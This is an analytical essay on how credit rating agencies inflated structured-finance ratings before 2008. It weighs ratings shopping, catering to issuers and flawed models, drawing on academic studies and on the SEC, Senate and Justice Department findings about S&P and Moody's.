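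With three agencies, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates is half the sum of the three pairwise gaps, and it averages 1.69s. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, the highest estimate exceeds the truth by half that amount on average, or 0.85s.

The bias also depends on how many AAA ratings the deal needs, because the strictest agency it uses sets the maximum size of the AAA tranche.

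| Agencies asked | AAA ratings needed | Estimate that sets the tranche size | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | The only one | 0 |
| Two | One | The higher | 0.56s too high |
| Three | One | The highest | 0.85s too high |
| Three | Two | The middle one | 0 |
| Two | Two | The lower | 0.56s too low |

Ratings shopping adds less error when honest agencies share a mistake. Suppose the errors of two agencies have a correlation of 0.9 because both use the same loan data and the same outlook for house prices. Picking the higher estimate then adds only 0.18s on average, where s is the standard deviation of each agency's error. The shared mistake remains in the rating whichever agency the issuer picks.

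### Complex securities and what investors infer

Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, and for most of that time upgrades were more common than downgrades. In *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) tried to explain why ratings would become biased only later. In their model, every agency gives an unbiased forecast, but an issuer can see several ratings and disclose only the best before auctioning the asset. Agencies give similar ratings to simple assets, so issuers gain little by shopping for ratings. As assets become more complex, ratings eventually differ enough for issuers to benefit from shopping.

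For example, suppose each extra percentage point of AAA is worth $100,000 to an issuer, and a second opinion costs $200,000 in fees and delay. If s is one percentage point, a second opinion adds 0.56 points on average, worth $56,000, so the issuer does not seek one. If s is five points, it adds 2.8 points, worth $282,000, so the issuer seeks a second opinion and uses the higher rating. Published ratings are then too high, even though the agencies have not changed their behaviour.

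The model assumes that investors do not correct for how the issuer selected the published rating. If they knew that every issuer had consulted two agencies and published the better opinion, they could subtract 0.56s from each rating and pay the right price on average. The published ratings would still be biased, but issuers would gain nothing from the bias.

Investors find it harder to correct for ratings shopping when they do not know how many agencies an issuer consulted. Griffin and colleagues cite a model by Francesco Sangiorgi and Chester Spatt (2011) in which agencies report truthfully. In that model, shopping does harm when issuers can hide ratings they solicited, but not when they must disclose every one, because investors can then work out an asset's value from the ratings solicited and the ratings granted.

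Suppose half of issuers consult one agency, while the other half consult two and publish the better opinion. Published ratings are then 0.28s too high on average. Careful investors who cannot tell which issuers consulted two agencies will subtract 0.28s from every rating. This penalizes the issuers who consulted only one and gives them a reason to consult a second.

CDO investors seem to have been wary of deals that only one of Moody's and S&P had rated. In a sample of 2,466 CDOs, Griffin and colleagues found that AAA notes from such deals yielded 5.2 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more. The difference was 8.8 basis points when S&P but not Moody's had rated the deal, and there was no clear difference when Moody's but not S&P had. In a smaller sample with better price data, the overall difference was 4.0 basis points. That was worth about $1.5 million on an average deal, three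 times the typical rating fee of $500,000, so an issuer had good reason to buy a second AAA rating.

### Agencies that bend

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) drops the assumption that agencies tell the truth. In its model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability p. The agency receives a private signal that is right with probability e, then proposes a rating. The issuer pays the fee only if it publishes that rating. If an investment with a good rating defaults, the agency loses some of its reputation, which costs it R.

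An agency that sees a bad signal can report it honestly and probably lose the fee, or call the investment good. The investment is bad with probability e, so the expected cost of lying is e × p × R. The agency has a reason to lie if the fee is larger than this cost.

Suppose the signal is right 80% of the time, a bad investment has a 25% chance of default, and the damage to the agency's reputation would cost it $4 million. Inflating the rating has an expected cost of $800,000, so a $500,000 fee is not worth it. If the chance of default falls to 10% in a boom, the expected cost drops to $320,000, and the same agency has a reason to inflate the rating.

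The model also depends on some investors trusting ratings. Bolton and colleagues suggest pension fund managers as an example, because their pay may depend little on how their investments turn out. Sophisticated investors such as hedge funds see through inflated ratings, so agencies profit from inflating them only because other investors are fooled. More investors trust ratings during booms, which gives agencies another reason to inflate them then.

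Two agencies could give investors more information than one, but they also give the issuer more chances to shop for a favorable rating. Bolton and colleagues find that under a broad range of assumptions, the market is less efficient with two agencies than with a monopoly. In their main model, the loss from a damaged reputation is fixed. When they instead derive it from the agency's future business, the monopoly is more efficient in every case.

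CDOs in 2006 were complicated products sold in a boom, so they fit both the complexity explanation and the reputation explanation. The timing of the failures therefore cannot show whether agencies compromised their standards. The number of ratings on each deal is a better test.

### Did bonds with one rating do worse?

If issuers shopped for ratings and agencies were honest, a single rating should be a bad sign, because another agency may have given a worse opinion that the issuer hid. Benmelech and Dlugosz tested this on 30,499 securities held by 534 ABS CDOs, comparing each security's rating at issue with its rating in January 2008.

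| Ratings at issue | Share of securities | Share of these downgraded by January 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | Not applicable |
| One | 6.2% | 12.8% |
| Two | 59.3% | 16.2% |
| Three | 26.8% | 21.8% |

After controlling for the year of issue and the type of security, Benmelech and Dlugosz found that bonds with one rating were 6.1 to 7.5 percentage points more likely to be downgraded, depending on the comparison group, as would be expected if issuers shopped for ratings. Bonds rated only by S&P were the most likely to be downgraded. Without these controls, downgrades were most common among bonds with three ratings, but two thirds of the bonds with one rating dated from 2004 and 2005, and relatively few were home equity securities, which performed badly.

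This evidence supports ratings shopping, but not strongly. Bonds with three ratings were still 2.7 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than bonds with two, which ratings shopping does not predict. In one version of the test, AAA bonds with a single rating had a downgrade risk 13.8 points higher, but another version found a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. The data also end before most of the downgrades.

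A more direct example came in December 2005, when S&P updated its CDO criteria and put 35 tranches from 18 deals under review. Fourteen of those deals had ratings from S&P alone. Mark Adelson, then at Nomura Securities, thought this probably reflected issuers shopping for ratings. S&P assumed zero correlation between industries, so issuers often needed less protection to get its AAA than other agencies would have required.

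Benmelech and Dlugosz caution that it is unclear whether ratings shopping caused the collapse, because more than 80% of the securities had two or three ratings. They add that a second rating does not prove independence. An issuer that can threaten to use only one agency may persuade both to relax their standards.

### When two agencies disagreed and both said AAA

Griffin and colleagues looked for this kind of catering among CDOs. They first assembled a broad sample of 2,790 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, with $1.8 trillion of AAA notes. Moody's and S&P had both rated 84.7% of those notes by value. Among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, both gave AAA ratings to 96.3% by value.

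The agencies agreed much less about the risks behind those ratings. For 716 CDOs, the researchers found the assumptions each agency used soon after issue. On the same deal, the two agencies' default probabilities differed by 30.3% on average and their default correlations by 57.2%. When the researchers ran both sets of assumptions through a copy of S&P's model, the share of a deal rated AAA differed by an average of six percentage points. Moody's assumptions were more lenient in 63% of the deals.

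Suppose S&P's model allows 70% of a CDO to be AAA and Moody's allows 80%. If the issuer needs a AAA rating from both and neither agency adjusts its result, the AAA tranche can be only 70% of the deal. Honest disagreement should thus make the AAA tranches of CDOs with two ratings smaller and safer, as in the last row of the earlier table. Catering to issuers would instead lead the stricter agency to raise its figure towards the more lenient agency's.

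Griffin and colleagues found that each agency made larger upward adjustments when its model was stricter than its competitor's. When S&P's model allowed ten percentage points less AAA than Moody's, S&P's upward adjustment was about seven points larger, after controlling for the deal's risk and other features. When Moody's model was stricter by ten points, Moody's upward adjustment was about 3.5 points larger. The agencies did not discuss their results with each other, but a banker could tell one what the other had said. Griffin and colleagues cite Eric Kolchinsky, who ran the Moody's team for ABS CDOs and testified that he had been able to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. He said the banker then went to another agency and still got two AAA ratings.

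Part of this result could come from how the researchers measured it. An unusually low model result increases both the adjustment and the gap with the other agency. This would happen even if every CDO had the same customary AAA share and neither agency knew the other's view. The estimate of seven points for S&P is less exposed because it controls for S&P's own model output. The estimate for Moody's is less secure because Moody's did not publish its output, and the researchers had to rebuild its model from documents. However, a test based only on the agencies' different assumptions gave a similar result for Moody's, between 2.7 and 5.8 points.

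An honest agency might also learn from a competitor. If two equally good analysts make independent errors, the best estimate is the average of their opinions, so each should move five points to close a ten-point gap. That is close to what the agencies did on average. But an agency that is learning honestly should adjust whether its competitor is stricter or more lenient. Moody's barely responded when S&P's model was stricter, although the difference between its upward and downward responses could have been due to chance. In the main test, S&P adjusted downwards when Moody's was stricter, but by less than it adjusted upwards when Moody's was more lenient. In a comparison of only the agencies' assumptions, S&P's responses were about equal in both directions.

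Griffin and colleagues suggest that S&P appeared to adjust AAA shares downward because underwriters designed deals around Moody's model. Suppose Moody's allows 79% AAA, the underwriter asks for 80%, and S&P's model would have allowed 85%. S&P then seems to have cut the AAA share by five points, but the underwriter never asked for more than 80%. Actual AAA shares were closer to Moody's model than to S&P's, differing by an average of 6.5 points from Moody's and 8.4 from S&P's.

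The link that Griffin and Tang had found between larger adjustments and deeper downgrades held at both agencies, which suggests that the agencies had not learned anything useful from each other. A one standard deviation increase in the adjustment raised the odds of a deeper downgrade by 93% at S&P and by 32% to 42% at Moody's. S&P also tended to cut a CDO further than Moody's did if S&P had used harsher assumptions at the start, though this result weakened when the researchers stopped controlling for several waves of mass downgrades. The agencies seem to have set aside their disagreements while they were selling ratings and returned to them afterwards. However, both results rely on the agencies' own downgrades.

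### Why two ratings were no safer than one

Griffin and colleagues also compared CDOs by whether they had an event of default, a formal notice that a deal has broken one of the conditions in its prospectus, for example by missing an interest payment. This measure does not depend on an agency's opinion of the CDO. After allowing for the year, the type of collateral and the yield at issue, CDOs rated by only one of Moody's and S&P had 63% lower odds of an event of default than those rated by both. Investors had accepted lower yields on the CDOs rated by both, even though these did worse.

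The difference came mainly from deals issued in 2006 and 2007. It also held within ABS CDOs, so collateral type does not explain the conflict with Benmelech and Dlugosz's result. They studied the bonds inside ABS CDOs, whereas Griffin and colleagues followed the CDOs themselves until June 2010.

Deals with two ratings did worse than deals with one, which is hard to explain by ratings shopping alone. If honest agencies had each refused to go beyond their own estimates, a deal that satisfied both should have been safer than one that satisfied only one. Catering, in which agencies relax their standards to match each other, would remove that added protection, but it does not by itself explain the worse performance. Issuers may have sought two ratings for weaker deals, or sold those deals to less careful buyers. Only 11% of the CDOs had a rating from just one of the two agencies, and these may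 have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. Among CDOs that Moody's rated, also having an S&P rating made no clear difference to later downgrades by Moody's once the researchers controlled for yield.

The agencies' responses to each other are therefore stronger evidence of catering than the poor record of deals with two ratings. Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot entirely rule out other interpretations. They also note that catering depends on shopping, since an agency has little reason to match a competitor unless the issuer can leave.

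### How uncertainty and incentives multiply each other

The earlier arithmetic can be extended to catering. Suppose a deal needs AAA ratings from two agencies, and the stricter one closes a share k of the gap between their estimates. The average error in the AAA share is then

−0.56s + k × 1.13s

The first term is the caution that two honest ratings would provide, and the second is how much of that caution catering removes. Catering has no effect if k is zero, because the agencies refuse to cater, or if s is zero, because they already agree.

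If the agencies' errors were independent and unbiased, the average gap of six points between their assumptions implies that s, the standard deviation of each agency's error, is about 5.3 points. On average, the AAA share would then be three points too small with no catering, right if the stricter agency closed half the gap, and three points too large if it closed all of it. S&P's estimated response, 0.7 of the gap, would make the share 1.2 points too large, and Moody's, 0.35 of the gap, would make it 0.9 points too small. On these figures, catering mainly removed the caution that a second rating should have added. The agencies' adjustments beyond their models were on average much larger than these effects, so matching a competitor can explain only part of them.

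A weak model can also make inflating ratings less risky for an agency. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, an agency whose signal is right 90% of the time takes a larger risk by ignoring bad news than one whose signal is right 60% of the time. But investors also value a good rating more if it comes from a precise model, so faking one is more profitable. Bolton and colleagues find that the overall effect of better models on ratings inflation is ambiguous.

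Competition can reward an honest mistake. Benmelech and Dlugosz note that if an agency's model is known to be too lenient, issuers will seek out that agency. Its error then affects a larger share of the market than it would if issuers chose agencies at random, and its competitors have a reason to loosen their own standards. It makes little sense here to divide the ratings inflation between the model and the incentive, because removing either one would remove most of it.

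## Whether leniency followed the fees

A model that is too lenient makes every rating it produces too high, whoever the client is. Researchers therefore look for favouritism by comparing ratings from the same model or of the same product that differ in how much money the agency had at stake. The model's error affects both sets of ratings, so it cancels out in the comparison. Any remaining difference may be the effect of fees, unless the two sets also differ in some other way.

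### Two departments in one agency

In a 2011 paper, Griffin and Tang studied a large agency where the ratings department graded new CDOs and dealt with the underwriters. A surveillance department then monitored the deals using the same model. Griffin and Tang compared the two departments' inputs for 355 CDOs issued between 2002 and 2007, all with a surveillance report within 180 days of the rating.

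The surveillance analysts assumed a correlation 14.9% higher on average than the ratings department did. The agency measured correlation as the standard deviation of the pool divided by what it would be if the assets were independent, so a value of 1 means no correlation. The ratings department's average was 1.78. The surveillance department's was 0.116 higher, which is 14.9% of the 0.78 above 1. Surveillance also rated the collateral at least one notch worse in 36.8% of the deals and at least one notch better in 9.9%.

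These inputs raised the scenario default rate, which a AAA tranche must survive, by 1.6 percentage points from an average of 32.5%. Griffin and Tang compared each deal's new rate with the break-even rate from the original rating. In 19.7% of the CDOs, the new rate exceeded the break-even rate for at least one AAA tranche, and the agency appears not to have changed those ratings.

The two departments may have looked at different collateral, because the agency often rated a CDO before its manager had bought all the assets. The gap might also reflect the months between the reports or the mortgage downturn of 2007. In an earlier draft, Griffin and Tang break down the results to check these possibilities.

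| CDOs | Number | Surveillance's correlation measure | Surveillance's collateral rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 75% of collateral bought | 54 | 0.01 lower | 0.20 notches worse |
| 76% to 95% bought | 84 | 0.24 higher | 0.36 notches worse |
| 96% to 100% bought | 218 | 0.10 higher | 0.43 notches worse |
| Reports up to three months apart | 149 | 0.11 higher | 0.13 notches worse |
| Reports three to six months apart | 206 | 0.12 higher | 0.56 notches worse |
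| Issued before 2007 | 266 | 0.09 higher | 0.42 notches worse |
| Issued in 2007 | 89 | 0.20 higher | 0.26 notches worse |
| ABS CDOs | 138 | 0.41 higher | 0.39 notches worse |
| CLOs | 201 | 0.07 lower | 0.37 notches worse |

The gap was smallest in the least complete deals, where it should have been largest if later purchases explained it. The 2007 downturn cannot explain why surveillance rated the collateral worse in earlier years. Elapsed time is harder to rule out for the collateral gap, which was four times larger when the reports were three to six months apart. Some bonds may have deteriorated between reports, or managers may have swapped them for worse ones. But the correlation gap was about the same regardless of the time between reports. An innocent explanation therefore remains possible for the collateral ratings but is less likely for the correlations.

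The correlation gap came from ABS CDOs. CLO issuers also paid fees, so analysts favouring every paying client would not explain it. The gap was close to zero at first and grew from 2005 to 2007. Pressure to win business in a booming market could have caused this growth, but so could honest difficulty in estimating the correlation between mortgage bonds.

AAA tranches later suffered deeper downgrades where surveillance assumed more correlation than the ratings department had. An extra unit on the correlation measure roughly doubled the odds of a deeper downgrade, after controls for the CDO's type and year. But the average gap was only about a ninth of a unit, which would raise the odds by about 9%. The gap in collateral ratings had no clear link with later downgrades.

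Surveillance analysts might also have been more skilled, although Griffin and Tang note that the ratings analysts were commonly thought to have better pay and more staff. The surveillance analysts worked for the same firm and may have felt pressure to support its existing ratings. If so, the comparison understates the effect of the conflict of interest.

### Issuers that brought more business

Large issuers had the most business to take elsewhere. In *Credit Ratings and the Evolution of the Mortgage-Backed Securities Market* (2010), He, Qian and Strahan compared private mortgage-backed securities sold by large and small issuers between 2000 and 2006. The agencies gave AAA ratings to a larger share of the large issuers' deals. When the market fell, large issuers' securities lost more value, both AAA and lower-rated, and the difference was concentrated among those issued from 2004 to 2006.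 He, Qian and Strahan also found, in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (2012), that investors had demanded higher yields on bonds from issuers with a large market share.

These patterns might have arisen even if the agencies did not favour large issuers. Large issuers may have bought loans that were worse in ways the agencies' models missed. An honest agency would then have overrated their deals by applying the same rules to everyone, while investors who knew more about the issuers would have asked for higher yields. Comparing issuers by market share cannot rule this out, because it does not separate an issuer's importance to the agency from its other characteristics.

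Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, dealt with this problem by using the fact that an issuer could matter more to one agency than to another. Between 1999 and 2011, for example, Moody's rated $105 billion of securities for Rabobank, S&P rated $32 billion and Fitch $21 billion. If Rabobank was a better issuer than its rivals, all three agencies had reason to rate its deals well, but only Moody's had an unusually large amount of business to lose.

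The main sample has 672 deals from 157 issuers, and all but 52 of the deals were European. Many deals had ratings from more than one agency, so the sample contains 1,404 deal-agency pairs. To score a whole deal, Efing and Hau converted each rating into the extra yield that investors typically required compared with AAA, which was about 26 basis points for A, 78 for BBB and 261 for junk. They then averaged these figures, weighted by tranche size. A deal with 90% AAA, 5% A and 5% BBB scores about 5 basis points. If the agency raised the BBB slice to A, the score would improve to about 2.6.

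A one standard deviation increase in the business an issuer shared with an agency, roughly a fourfold increase, was associated with a 41% better score, or 4 basis points on an average of 10. The 41% comes from a logarithmic approximation, and the exact figure is about 34%. Efing and Hau controlled for late payments on the loans, cash reserves, insurance, surplus collateral, the number of tranches, the asset type, the country, the date and the issuer.

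The link held at all three agencies and was nearly three times as strong for deals issued from 2004 to 2006 as for those issued before 2004 or after 2008. It was close to zero for deals with a single tranche and grew with each extra tranche, which fits the idea that favours are easier to hide in complex deals.

In a simpler comparison without most of these controls, Moody's required an average of 33% of a deal to sit beneath the AAA tranches, but only 26% for the tenth of issuers that brought it the most business. These issuers' loans were no better. In the deals with data on late payments, 1.44% of their loans were at least 90 days late after nine months, compared with 1.24% across all issuers.

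Controlling for the issuer rules out the explanation that important clients were better at their jobs, but it leaves open reverse causation. Suppose Moody's honestly thought Dutch mortgages safer than S&P did. It would have given Rabobank better ratings, and Rabobank would have sent it more business, without any favouritism. Efing and Hau measured shared business from six months before each deal to six months after it, and their alternative measures also included later business. They controlled for the country of the loans but not for differences between the agencies' views of each country. Ratings shopping among honest agencies could therefore explain at least part of the result.

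### Changes in ownership and in who paid

Moody's became a listed company in 2000, which may have put its managers under more pressure to increase profits. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2014), whom Griffin cites as evidence that agencies gave in to conflicts of interest, tested whether its corporate bond ratings changed as a result. They used S&P as a benchmark and calculated

(Moody's after − Moody's before) − (S&P after − S&P before)

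Subtracting the change in S&P's ratings from the change in Moody's removes the effect of anything that influenced both agencies equally, such as a recession. Moody's ratings of both new and existing bonds became significantly more favourable than S&P's. The shift was greater for large issuers, for financial companies that also sold a lot of structured debt, and for firms that stood to gain more from a slightly higher rating.

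The calculation would produce the same result if Moody's had stayed the same and S&P had become stricter for its own reasons. This is a serious alternative that the design does not rule out. A general tightening at S&P would not easily explain why the gap was wider for the clients that mattered most to Moody's, but S&P might have had particular doubts about financial companies.

S&P's own move to issuer-pays is a more direct test of whether ratings depend on who pays. *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?* (Bae, Driss and Roberts, 2017) reviews a study of that change by Jiang and colleagues (2012), which also concerns corporate bonds. Investors paid S&P for its ratings until 1974, by which time issuers were already paying Moody's. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch and similar afterwards. S&P's ratings rose most for riskier bonds and for large, frequent issuers.

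S&P might also have learned more about companies once it began working for them, or decided to align its scale with Moody's. The comparison with Moody's cannot rule out either explanation, because each would have affected only S&P's ratings. But better information should raise some ratings and lower others, so it is a weaker explanation for an overall rise.

Strobl and Xia (2012) compared S&P's ratings of US corporate bonds from 1999 to 2009 with those of Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors. S&P was more generous to companies that looked likely to bring it new business or to leave, such as those with a lot of short-term debt to replace or a newly appointed chief executive. The difference averaged about a fifth of a notch. But the comparison cannot fully exclude the possibility that the two agencies honestly disagreed about how risky short-term debt or a change of leadership is.

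Covitz and Harrison (2003) found evidence against favouritism in about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002. Investors anticipated less of the news about large issuers than about smaller ones. If the agencies had protected large clients by delaying downgrades, investors should have anticipated more of it, marking down those clients' bonds long before the agencies acted.

Bae and colleagues conclude that catering was much more moderate in corporate bonds than in structured products, where a few investment banks controlled most of the business. The fifth of a notch found in corporate bonds is therefore a poor guide to how much CDO ratings were inflated. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) recounts the agencies' defence that only securitized products were rated inaccurately, and that their complexity was the cause. Even modest favours in corporate bonds weaken that defence.

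Cornaggia and colleagues found that ratings were less accurate for more complex securities, and they also linked accuracy to revenue. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* reports that structured products were Moody's largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008 and defaulted unusually often for their ratings. But comparing whole markets cannot separate the effect of fees from the effects of complexity and the housing crash.

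### How much of the error fees could explain

Suppose a tranche needs 40% protection to merit a AAA rating. An honest agency with a weak model would require 25%, but the actual agency requires 23% from ordinary clients and 20% from its best ones. A study that compares clients will find the difference of three percentage points but miss the two points of leniency that everyone received, so it will underestimate the effect of the conflict. It will also miss the 15 points caused by the weak model, which are most of the error.

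The surveillance department had less reason than the ratings department to please issuers, but it made nearly the same large error about default correlation. In a pool of 200 identical assets, the ratings department's average correlation measure of 1.78 implies a default correlation of about 0.011, and the surveillance department's figure implies about 0.013. Some CDO specialists estimated an asset correlation of 0.8 for BBB mortgage bonds, which would mean a default correlation of about 0.33, using S&P's default probability for those bonds.

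Adopting the surveillance assumptions would have cut the average AAA share that the model allowed from 67.5% to 66.0%, according to the earlier draft by Griffin and Tang. In an average ABS CDO that lost 65% of its value, those 1.5 points of extra protection would have reduced the AAA holders' loss from 56% to 55%. The correlation gap was about three and a half times as large for ABS CDOs as for the whole sample. If the extra protection had been larger by the same factor, AAA holders would still have lost 53%.

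Favours to important clients could have mattered more. Efing and Hau found that a one standard deviation increase in the business between an issuer and a rating agency was associated with roughly a quarter less protection beneath the AAA tranches. The table applies that estimate to two kinds of US security, using average losses from Ospina and Uhlig's data. The estimate comes mostly from European deals, so the results show only the possible scale of the effect.

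| Security | Loss on the pool | AAA loss with the favour | AAA loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDO made of BBB mortgage bonds | 71% | 61% (25% protection) | 57% (33% protection) |
| Alt-A RMBS | 10.9% | 5.2% (6% protection) | 3.2% (8% protection) |

A favour of this size would account for more than a third of the AAA loss on the Alt-A deal, because losses there only just exceeded the protection. It would make little difference to the CDO, where losses far exceeded what any plausible change in protection could absorb.

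Managers may have kept a lenient model to win business, so the shared part of the error was not necessarily honest. None of these comparisons would have detected that.

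## Commercial pressure on the choice of models

A manager who delays a stricter model to avoid losing business can keep ratings generous without any analyst lying. The evidence that business concerns influenced the choice of models comes from internal documents and from people who worked on the models, and official investigators collected most of it.

### The official investigations

The SEC reported first, in July 2008. Its staff examined Fitch, Moody's and S&P from January 2004 onwards, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Staff Report On Credit Rating Agencies*. They found that the agencies had struggled with the growing number and complexity of mortgage deals since 2002. None had comprehensive written procedures for rating RMBS and CDOs. The agencies' motives are harder to establish because, according to a passage of the staff's findings quoted by Corporate Law and Governance (2008), they had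 not always documented significant parts of the rating process. In the same passage, the staff found that the agencies had not always managed conflicts of interest appropriately.

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations held a hearing on 23 April 2010 with four former agency employees and five current or former executives. The hearing record, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), includes dozens of internal emails. In its 2011 report, the subcommittee blamed the agencies' pursuit of market share, as well as inaccurate models, thin staffing and the failure to apply new models to old deals.

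In the FCIC's final report, published in January 2011, the majority treated the agencies' failures as essential to the crisis. It blamed the failures at Moody's on flawed models, pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, the drive for market share, and too few resources. Three dissenting commissioners, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, agreed that the agencies had wrongly rated mortgage securities as safe, but also blamed investors for not looking behind the ratings. Peter Wallison dissented separately and attributed the crisis mainly to government housing policy. The commissioners were arguing about the causes of the whole crisis, so their disagreement does little to explain why the ratings were wrong.

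The Justice Department began investigating S&P in November 2009, according to Holder, the attorney general at the time, and sued in 2013. S&P settled in 2015 for $1.375 billion, and Moody's settled in 2017 for about $864 million. Each company accepted a statement of facts as part of its settlement. These statements are more useful than most of the other evidence because they trace some decisions over months or years.

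### Data, research money and staff

Frank Raiter ran S&P's residential mortgage ratings from 1995 to 2005. In *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter*, Raiter (2010) recalls that S&P had no performance data of its own on individual loans when he arrived, and relied on its customers for the data in its 1996 model, which used about 250,000 loans. The next major version, in 2002 or 2003, used about 650,000, and by then S&P had collected data on 2.8 million loans for the version after that.

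By early 2004, preliminary work on the larger dataset suggested that the existing model underestimated the risk of some Alt-A and subprime loans. S&P did not adjust the model until March 2005, and as far as Raiter knows it never introduced the version based on 2.8 million loans. His group asked for money to develop that version in the 2003, 2004 and 2005 budgets. Senior managers refused each time and gave no reason.

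Raiter blames managers who wanted higher profits and saw data and staff as costs. He doesn't claim that they feared losing mortgage deals, and notes that S&P already rated between 92% and 96% of the market. If managers refused to fund a more accurate model only because it would bring in no extra revenue, their decision was honest model error as defined earlier, even if it was negligent.

The sender of an S&P email from March 2005 gave a different reason for the delay. He or she complained that version 6.0 of the mortgage model, probably the one Raiter describes, could have come out months earlier if staff had not had "to massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share". The email is stronger evidence of a commercial motive than Raiter's testimony because the sender wrote it before the crash and had no obvious reason to invent the complaint. Both accounts could be true, since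 managers could have underfunded the project and also pressed the modellers to soften its results.

Raiter believes the new model would have made the riskiest loans unprofitable to securitize, but this is uncertain. According to the same email, S&P had known for some time that subprime bonds rated B and BB needed more protection, as did Alt-A bonds rated B, BB and BBB. The list did not include AAA bonds, or the BBB subprime bonds that filled so many CDOs. The 2.8 million loans also came largely from years of rising house prices. The new model might have raised the cost of the weakest deals, but it would not necessarily have predicted what a national crash would do to the senior tranches.

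S&P also saved money on staffing. Raiter estimates that between 1995 and 2005 his group's revenue grew tenfold and its number of ratings five- or sixfold, without a similar increase in staff. Several managing directors asked S&P's chief criteria officer for structured finance how many ratings an analyst could handle in a month without losing quality. They hoped his answer would force the firm to hire more people, but he never gave one.

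*Statement of Gary Witt* (Witt, 2010) describes similar problems in Moody's CDO group, where Witt was a managing director from March 2004 to September 2005. Witt says that deal volume was growing by 50% a year and that investment banks often hired away his best analysts. He lost an experienced quantitative analyst to an insurance company because his boss would not pay another $20,000 a year. He had no independent research staff, and worked on new methods at night and at weekends.

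Clients could influence who reviewed their deals. In late 2004 or early 2005, a banker at Goldman Sachs asked Witt to keep Richard Michalek, a Moody's lawyer, off the bank's CDOs for a year because his thorough reviews of deal documents were increasing the banks' legal bills. Witt agreed because he feared that a complaint to his superiors would cost Michalek his job. No analyst had to change a rating, but the request removed a reviewer who was good at finding problems from Goldman's deals.

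### A slower release for S&P's CDO model

In 2004, S&P began work on a new version of CDO Evaluator, the software that calculated how many defaults a CDO tranche had to survive. According to the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* for S&P (2015), the head of S&P's global CDO group wanted the update to have little effect on CDOs backed by junk-rated debt, where S&P already had plenty of business. He wanted ratings on investment-grade deals to improve by two or three notches, so that S&P could win more business rating synthetic CDOs, which use credit default swaps instead of bonds.

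These goals specified the model's results before anyone had finished the analysis. By the group head's own account, he and another manager also resisted a senior analyst's proposed changes because they thought the changes would hurt S&P's market share. In May 2004 he told colleagues to begin testing a table of default rates with customers. He had developed the table himself, and he later said that testing it was partly a business decision. S&P did not adopt the table, whether because of the technical objections or for some other reason.

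The next version of S&P's CDO model was due some time after 11 July 2005, and S&P sent information about it to the investment banks that arranged CDOs. On 18 and 19 July, an S&P manager responsible for client relations emailed colleagues a summary of one bank's response. The bank said that S&P's existing model gave CDOs with weaker collateral better ratings than Moody's or Fitch's did, and that the new model would remove this advantage. It also said that the new model would not win S&P enough higher-quality deals to compensate, because competitors were already more generous on those.

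On 20 July the managing director in charge of the CDO group told the head of structured finance that S&P had "toned down and slowed down" the release while it considered how to deal with such results. She mentioned the bank's warning about lost business opportunities. S&P released the update that December, about five months late.

The managing director's report is unusually direct evidence that commercial interests influenced S&P's choice of model, because it connects the delay to the client's complaint. The objection she passed on was about lost business, not accuracy. S&P could still have had a legitimate reason to consult banks, which might have found errors in the software. S&P did not concede that it had also weakened the model before releasing it.

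### Moody's hidden standard for AAA

On 18 March 2004, an internal memo warned Moody's executives that the firm might be unable to compete for synthetic CDOs under its existing AAA standard. Moody's loosened the standard that year and kept the looser version for more than four years, according to the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* for Moody's (2017).

On 15 April the committee that set structured finance policy asked a task force to study whether the firm's published limits on expected loss were right. In the meantime, it allowed some synthetic CDOs to qualify for AAA using the geometric mean of the limits for AAA and Aa1, the next grade down. (The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product.) At ten years the limits were 0.0055% and 0.055%, which gives

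√(0.0055% × 0.055%) ≈ 0.0174%

| Standard | Highest expected loss over ten years | Expected loss on a $1 million bond |
|---|---|---|
| Published AAA limit | 0.0055% | $55 |
| Geometric mean, allowed from April 2004 | 0.0174% | $174 |
| Arithmetic mean, also allowed from May 2006 | 0.0303% | $303 |
| Published Aa1 limit | 0.055% | $550 |

The committee had a technical argument for loosening the AAA limit, which its minutes describe as far stricter than the limits for other grades when compared with actual defaults on corporate bonds. The minutes also call the limit "a serious business issue for synthetics" and record that Moody's would make no formal announcement. Moody's then built the looser limit into its public rating software, where an outside user would not easily have noticed it.

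By 2005 Moody's had extended the looser limit to CDOs that held actual bonds. Many of the banks that arranged CDOs knew about it, but Moody's did not tell the general market. The task force proposed a revised table of limits in 2005, which the committee accepted conditionally and then rejected. But in May 2006 the committee let every structured finance group choose between the published limit, the geometric mean and the even looser arithmetic mean.

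From May 2007, Moody's own CDO analysts assumed a higher default probability for AAA CDO bonds when they rated CDOs made from other CDOs, because they knew that Moody's had rated those bonds against a looser limit than its published standard. Investors who bought the same bonds had no warning that the limit was looser.

Moody's stopped using the looser limit in November 2008, after mass downgrades, and again told nobody outside the company. In 2010 it removed the limit from its software and announced that AAA results would be about half a notch more conservative, without explaining why.

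A rater with no commercial stake might also have found the old limit too strict. But it would have had little reason to loosen the limit before the research was finished, keep the looser version after rejecting the new table, or hide the change from investors. The secrecy is stronger evidence of a conflict than the mention of business in the minutes, because a good technical argument would still have been convincing once published.

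The looser limit still accounts for only a small part of the losses. In Witt's example of a CDO of mid-ranked mortgage bonds, each extra percentage point of protection cuts a senior tranche's expected loss by about 23%. At that rate, a limit about three times as loose would allow roughly 4.5 points less protection. The average ABS CDO lost 65% of its value, and restoring those points would have reduced its AAA holders' loss from 56% to about 54%.

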